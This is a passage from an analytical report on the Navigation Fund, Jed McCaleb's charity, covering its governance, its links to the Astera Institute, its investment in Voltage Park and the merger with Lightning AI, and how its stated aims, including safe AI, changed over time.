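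Changing the rule would also cause problems for other charities. The Council on Foundations raised concerns about the 2017 proposal, and Ropes & Gray warned that it could make things harder for charities that get much of their money from donor-advised funds. A food bank might have hundreds of supporters who give anonymously through such accounts. Under the proposal, the IRS would treat them all as one person and cap what they gave at 2%. A narrower rule for charities that get most of their money from a single account would address cases like the Navigation Fund without affecting the food bank.

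### Who runs it?

Coman-Hidy, who previously led the animal welfare charity The Humane League, is president. Andrea Gunn is executive vice president and received $295,626 in 2024. Both worked full time, as did the programme officers for criminal justice, farm animals and open science.

The board is unpaid and part-time. Its chair is Seemay Chou, a biologist who runs the research company Arcadia Science. She and McCaleb together signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away most of their fortune. According to Grantable, she spent an hour and a half a week on the role of chair in 2024. The other members were Jeff Gramm, Jen Pahlka and, until July 2024, Randall O'Reilly.

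McCaleb is not on the list, and a Form 990 has to include every officer and director, so he very probably had no formal vote in 2024. He could still have a lot of influence. If the grant came from his account at SVCF, SVCF probably made it on his advice, and he may have had a say in who would run the fund. Chou also works closely with him elsewhere. Knowing who can appoint and remove the fund's directors would be better evidence than his absence from the list, but that information does not seem to be public.

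### The Astera Institute

McCaleb's role is much more public at the Astera Institute, the science and AI research nonprofit he founded in 2020. Tax data published by Granted lists him as its unpaid president, and Astera describes him as co-founder and head of its work on neuroscience and artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human abilities). Chou, the other co-founder, runs the foundation side. Astera does its own research, hosts scientists for 12 to 18 months and invests in companies, so grants to other charities are a small part of its work.

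Astera is a private foundation with $2.62 billion in assets in 2024, about twice the Navigation Fund's. It received $1.32 billion in contributions in 2021. This was separate from SVCF's $1.309 billion, which arrived two years later at a different organisation. Granted does not list the donor, but McCaleb is by far the most likely, since he founded Astera and was selling XRP in 2021 at the highest prices he had yet received.

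The Navigation Fund and Astera keep separate accounts, but they share Chou and have moved work between them. The Navigation Fund has closed its open science programme, and Grantable's *Open Science Grants* reports that Astera will continue that work. Other donors have also paired a public charity with a private foundation. According to its *Form 990* (2024), the Skoll Fund is a charity formally attached to SVCF that works alongside the private Skoll Foundation. Cause IQ lists the Navigation Fund as independent, so it has no such formal tie to SVCF.

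Astera's accounts also suggest that private foundation status would not have guaranteed faster giving by the Navigation Fund. Astera was required to distribute $125.8 million for 2024. It made $83.3 million in grants that year, including $81.7 million to two sponsors of donor-advised funds. Such transfers can count towards the required 5%, even if the money then stays in an account. In 2017, the IRS asked whether they should count only if the sponsor agrees to pass the money on within a set time, according to Mondaq's *How Donors, Advisors and Grantees of Donor Advised Funds May Be Impacted*.

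## What did the fund first say it was for, and has it kept to that?

When the Navigation Fund introduced itself in late 2023, it listed five areas: safe AI, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform, open science and climate change. It had dropped safe AI from the list by mid-2025 and open science by February 2026, while the other three remain. There is no public sign that the fund ever gave much to AI safety. It probably put far more money into Voltage Park, a company that rents out AI chips, than into all its grants together.

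### Voltage Park

The fund first received wide press coverage through Voltage Park. At the end of October 2023, Reuters' *Crypto billionaire's nonprofit buys $500 million of AI data center chips* reported that the company had 24,000 Nvidia H100s, then among the most sought-after chips for training AI. They cost roughly $500 million, or a little over $20,000 each. Some were running, and Voltage Park planned to have the rest working by about February 2024, at sites in Texas, Virginia and Washington.

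ChatGPT's success had made such chips scarce, and small companies struggled to get any. Voltage Park offered them short rentals, and *More Cloud GPUs on the Way* gives the price as $1.89 an hour. Renting out every chip at that price for a year would have brought in just under $400 million, before paying for electricity, buildings and staff. No rental company keeps all its chips rented all the time, but the purchase could plausibly have paid for itself within a few years if prices held.

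Voltage Park was a for-profit company that the fund owned outright, which US law allows, though some reports called it a nonprofit. If the fund had rented out the chips itself, it would probably have owed tax on the income, and a business that large could have endangered its charitable status. A separate company normally pays corporate tax on its profits and can then pass the rest to its owner as dividends, which a charity usually receives tax-free. Reuters reported that any profit would go to the fund, and that McCaleb neither ran Voltage Park nor sat on its board.

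NeuronFeed's *Voltage Park* says the fund bought the chips and transferred them to the company as its starting capital. The fund may have added a lot more later. ChainCatcher's *Lightning AI merges with Voltage Park, supported by Ripple co-founders* (2026), which relays a Forbes report, puts the fund's contribution at $900 million and calls it a grant. It can't have been a grant in the tax sense, because the fund reported only $39.2 million in grants for 2023 and 2024 combined. It was much more likely an investment, which the fund would have kept on its books as an asset.

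The fund's accounts are consistent with an investment of about that size. Subtracting $900 million from its assets at the end of 2023 leaves about $408 million. The $19 million it earned in 2024 would be a 4.7% return on that remainder, close to what short-term US government debt paid. This assumes that the fund had invested most of the $900 million by early 2024, and other combinations of assets could produce the same income. Still, around two-thirds of the endowment was probably in one company. The same calculation suggests that Voltage Park paid the fund little or nothing in dividends in 2024.

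### Renting out chips while funding AI safety

Many people who worry about advanced AI want it to develop more slowly, so that there is time to make it safe, and a chip shortage helps with that. Voltage Park's chief executive, Eric Park, wanted to relieve the shortage and "accelerate cutting-edge work in AI", as quoted in Silicon UK's *Nonprofit Plans To Lease 24,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs For AI*. NeuronFeed names two AI startups among the early customers, Imbue and Character.AI, neither of which was mainly a safety organisation.

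The purchase can reasonably be defended. Nvidia could sell nearly every H100 it made, so the purchase probably affected who got the chips more than how many there were. Safety researchers outside the big AI companies also need chips, and Voltage Park said it wanted to serve universities, nonprofits and young companies as well as large ones. It later joined a US government pilot that gives researchers access to computing power, according to the NSF, the science agency that leads the pilot.

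The profits could also have paid for safety work if the company had paid dividends and the fund had spent them on AI safety, but there is little evidence of either. The investment probably had little effect on the speed of AI progress. It had a larger effect on the fund, which could not give away money tied up in chips. If the $900 million figure is right, the fund invested about 23 times as much in Voltage Park as it gave away in its first two years of grantmaking.

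### The merger with Lightning AI

On 21 January 2026, Voltage Park announced that it had completed a merger with Lightning AI, which makes software for building and running AI models. The merged company is called Lightning AI, and Lightning's founder, William Falcon, is its chief executive. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), which advised Voltage Park, put the merged company's value at over $2.5 billion.

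Lightning AI announced that the merged company had more than 36,000 chips, including newer models than the H100, and annual recurring revenue of over $500 million. The two businesses together had $18 million in 2024. Annual recurring revenue is roughly what current customers would pay over a year if they all stayed, so it does not show whether the company makes a profit.

The fund kept a "significant stake" in Lightning, according to ChainCatcher, but its size does not appear to be public. At a valuation of $2.5 billion, each 10% would be worth $250 million, and the fund would need about 36% to match an investment of $900 million. It may have to sell shares before it can use this money for grants, because it must now share any profits with Lightning's other owners, and fast-growing companies often pay no dividends.

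The merger also makes the conflict with AI safety harder to dismiss. In 2023 Voltage Park presented itself mostly as helping people who could not get chips. The merger announcement quotes Misha Laskin, chief executive of Reflection AI, as saying that "frontier labs" had been waiting for what the two companies were building. These labs develop the most capable AI models, which are the main concern of most AI safety work.

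### What the launch statement promised

At its launch, the fund's website had a short paragraph on each of the five areas. Under "Safe AI", the fund wrote that it would "explore opportunities to promote altruistic and beneficial outcomes from AI", but it did not mention catastrophes, loss of control or technical research. Almost any benevolent AI project could have qualified, so the fund did not commit itself to much.

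The fund did plan to hire someone for the work. It advertised six posts: a director of operations, a grants and operations coordinator, and programme officers for safe AI, climate, criminal justice reform and open science. Farm animal welfare was the only area without a vacancy, perhaps because Coman-Hidy already knew that field from running The Humane League.

It is unclear whether anyone took the AI job. Grantable's list of the fund's best-paid staff in 2024 includes programme officers for criminal justice and farm animals, who earned $171,116 and $157,545, but apparently none for AI. The AI job was advertised at $200,000 or more, so anyone who held it for the whole year should have been near the top of that list. The fund could have hired someone late in the year or used outside advisers.

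### Was it $20 million a year for AI safety, or for everything?

Vincent Weisser announced the fund on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, in a post whose title included "$20M annually for AI safety". Eevee🔹's July 2024 entry on the forum's wiki instead gave $20 million a year as the fund's target for all its grants. The entry cited only Weisser's post and a Forbes page about McCaleb, so its figure is very probably a misreading of Weisser's. A later version of the entry omits the figure.

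The size of the fund also favours Weisser's version. A budget of $20 million a year for all five areas would have been only about 1.5% of the fund's assets, and the fund granted well over $20 million in 2024. Spending that much on one area would have been ambitious but affordable. But the fund's launch statement did not mention any amount, so Weisser's title is the only known source for the plan.

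The fund almost certainly did not spend $20 million on AI safety in either of its first two years. In 2023, its grants totaled $4.1 million. Cause IQ attributes $2 million of that to 17 farm animal groups, $1.6 million to criminal justice and $375,000 to five climate groups, which leaves about $0.1 million for everything else.

In 2024, $20 million would have been 57% of the money the fund granted. Grantable counts nine grants that year, and none of the examples it gives was for AI safety. Some of the $15.4 million for Vanguard Charitable, or of the roughly $14 million that went to California, could have reached AI safety groups later. But nearly all the rest went to New York University for a different purpose, so about two-thirds of those two amounts combined would have had to go to AI safety to reach $20 million.

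### From safe AI to digital sentience

The Navigation Fund gave New York University $5 million towards an endowment for its Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy. The centre, led by the philosopher Jeff Sebo, studies the sentience and moral status of animals and AI systems. Another funder, Polaris Ventures, gave $1 million, according to Daily Nous' *NYU Receives $6 Million for Mind, Ethics, & Policy Center* (2024).

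The centre's work on AI is about whether AI systems themselves could be harmed, while AI safety is mostly about the harm they could do, so it would be a mistake to count this grant as AI safety funding. The fund seems to have made the same distinction, since it gave the grant's purpose as "new program area" in its 2024 tax return. The subject is arguably closer to the fund's work on farm animals, because both involve deciding how much nonhuman suffering should count.

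The fund also helped run a Digital Sentience Consortium with Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, and a funder called Macroscopic Ventures. Freitas-Groff (2025) announced the consortium in May 2025 in *Digital sentience funding opportunities*. It offered research fellowships, fellowships for people changing careers, and grants for applied projects. Longview Philanthropy's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* lists possible topics such as measuring good and bad experiences in computer systems, testing whether AI models can reliably report on their own internal states, and proposing legal standards for recognising digital minds. Researchers could get one or two years of funding, with stipends of up to $125,000 a year. It is unclear how much of the money came from the Navigation Fund.

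This work still had some connection to safety, because Longview wanted applicants who understood how digital sentience relates to the risk of AI causing a global catastrophe. The fund then transferred this work to the Astera Institute too, so it funded digital sentience directly for perhaps a year and a half.

### How the list shrank

The table shows the areas the fund listed on four dates. The July 2025 list comes from Research Connect's *The Navigation Fund: AI for Open Science*, a notice for one of the fund's last open science programmes. The two later lists come from stored copies of the fund's home page.

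| Area | Late 2023 | July 2025 | November 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm animal welfare | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal justice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Open science | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Safe AI | Yes | No | No | No |
| Digital sentience | No | Yes | No | No |

The fund does not appear to have explained why it dropped safe AI. It may not have found the right person to run the programme, or it may have decided that other donors were already funding the field well enough. Owning Voltage Park could also have made the work awkward, although that is speculation.

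The move of open science is easier to understand, because Astera can test new ways of sharing results on its own research. It does not let its money or staff time go towards journal publications, and it openly releases what it funds. The Navigation Fund still expects the research it pays for to follow similar rules.

The fund has not kept the same aims in all its surviving areas. In February 2026 it described its farm animal work almost word for word as it had in 2023. But it had renamed "Criminal Justice Reform" to "Transforming Criminal Justice" and hoped for a future that did not rely on prisons. Its original statement had asked only for a fairer and safer system.

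By May 2026 the fund had also added nuclear safety, through a partnership with Longview, according to Granted AI's *Navigation Fund*. That listing is headed "AI Safety and Governance" and invites AI safety groups to apply, but the text it copies from the fund's own grants page does not mention AI safety. The fund also wrote on its grants page that it normally invites applicants, to save others from wasting time on proposals it can't support.

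In February 2026, the Navigation Fund said it was giving over $60 million a year, at least 70% more than it granted in 2024. That increase is plausible for a young organisation that was still hiring in its first year, but it is hard to check without the 2025 tax return. The total may also include other donors' money, since the page that gave the figure also offered to run pooled funds and pass on grants for other philanthropists.

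### McCaleb's own statements

McCaleb does not seem to have explained publicly what he wants the Navigation Fund to do. The closest he has come is the letter he and Chou wrote when they signed the Giving Pledge, *Seemay Chou and Jed McCaleb* (2025). In it, they promised to give away "the vast majority of our wealth during our lifetime" and to support ideas "that have no other home", but did not mention the fund, AI, animals, prisons or climate change.

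The letter reads more like a description of Astera than of the fund. McCaleb and Chou wrote that "as a scientist and an engineer" they hoped to contribute their own expertise, and that they preferred to learn by trying things. That fits poorly with paying for campaigns against cages for hens. In *Sharpening Astera's focus*, McCaleb and Chou (2026) made much the same argument about work that falls between public funding and private markets. They then narrowed Astera to two subjects because they knew them personally. These were intelligence, both biological and artificial, and AI-enabled life sciences.

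McCaleb's interest in AI has therefore outlasted the fund's. Astera employs an AI safety researcher, Steve Byrnes, but puts more effort into studying how the brain works and how that might lead to general intelligence. Astera describes McCaleb's aims as "accelerating progress, expanding potential, and increasing net happiness". Farm animal welfare could easily count as increasing happiness, and Voltage Park as accelerating progress.

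The pledge is a moral commitment and is not legally binding. It concerns money that McCaleb and Chou still have, and the $1.3 billion had reached the fund two years earlier. They did not say whether the fund would receive any more.
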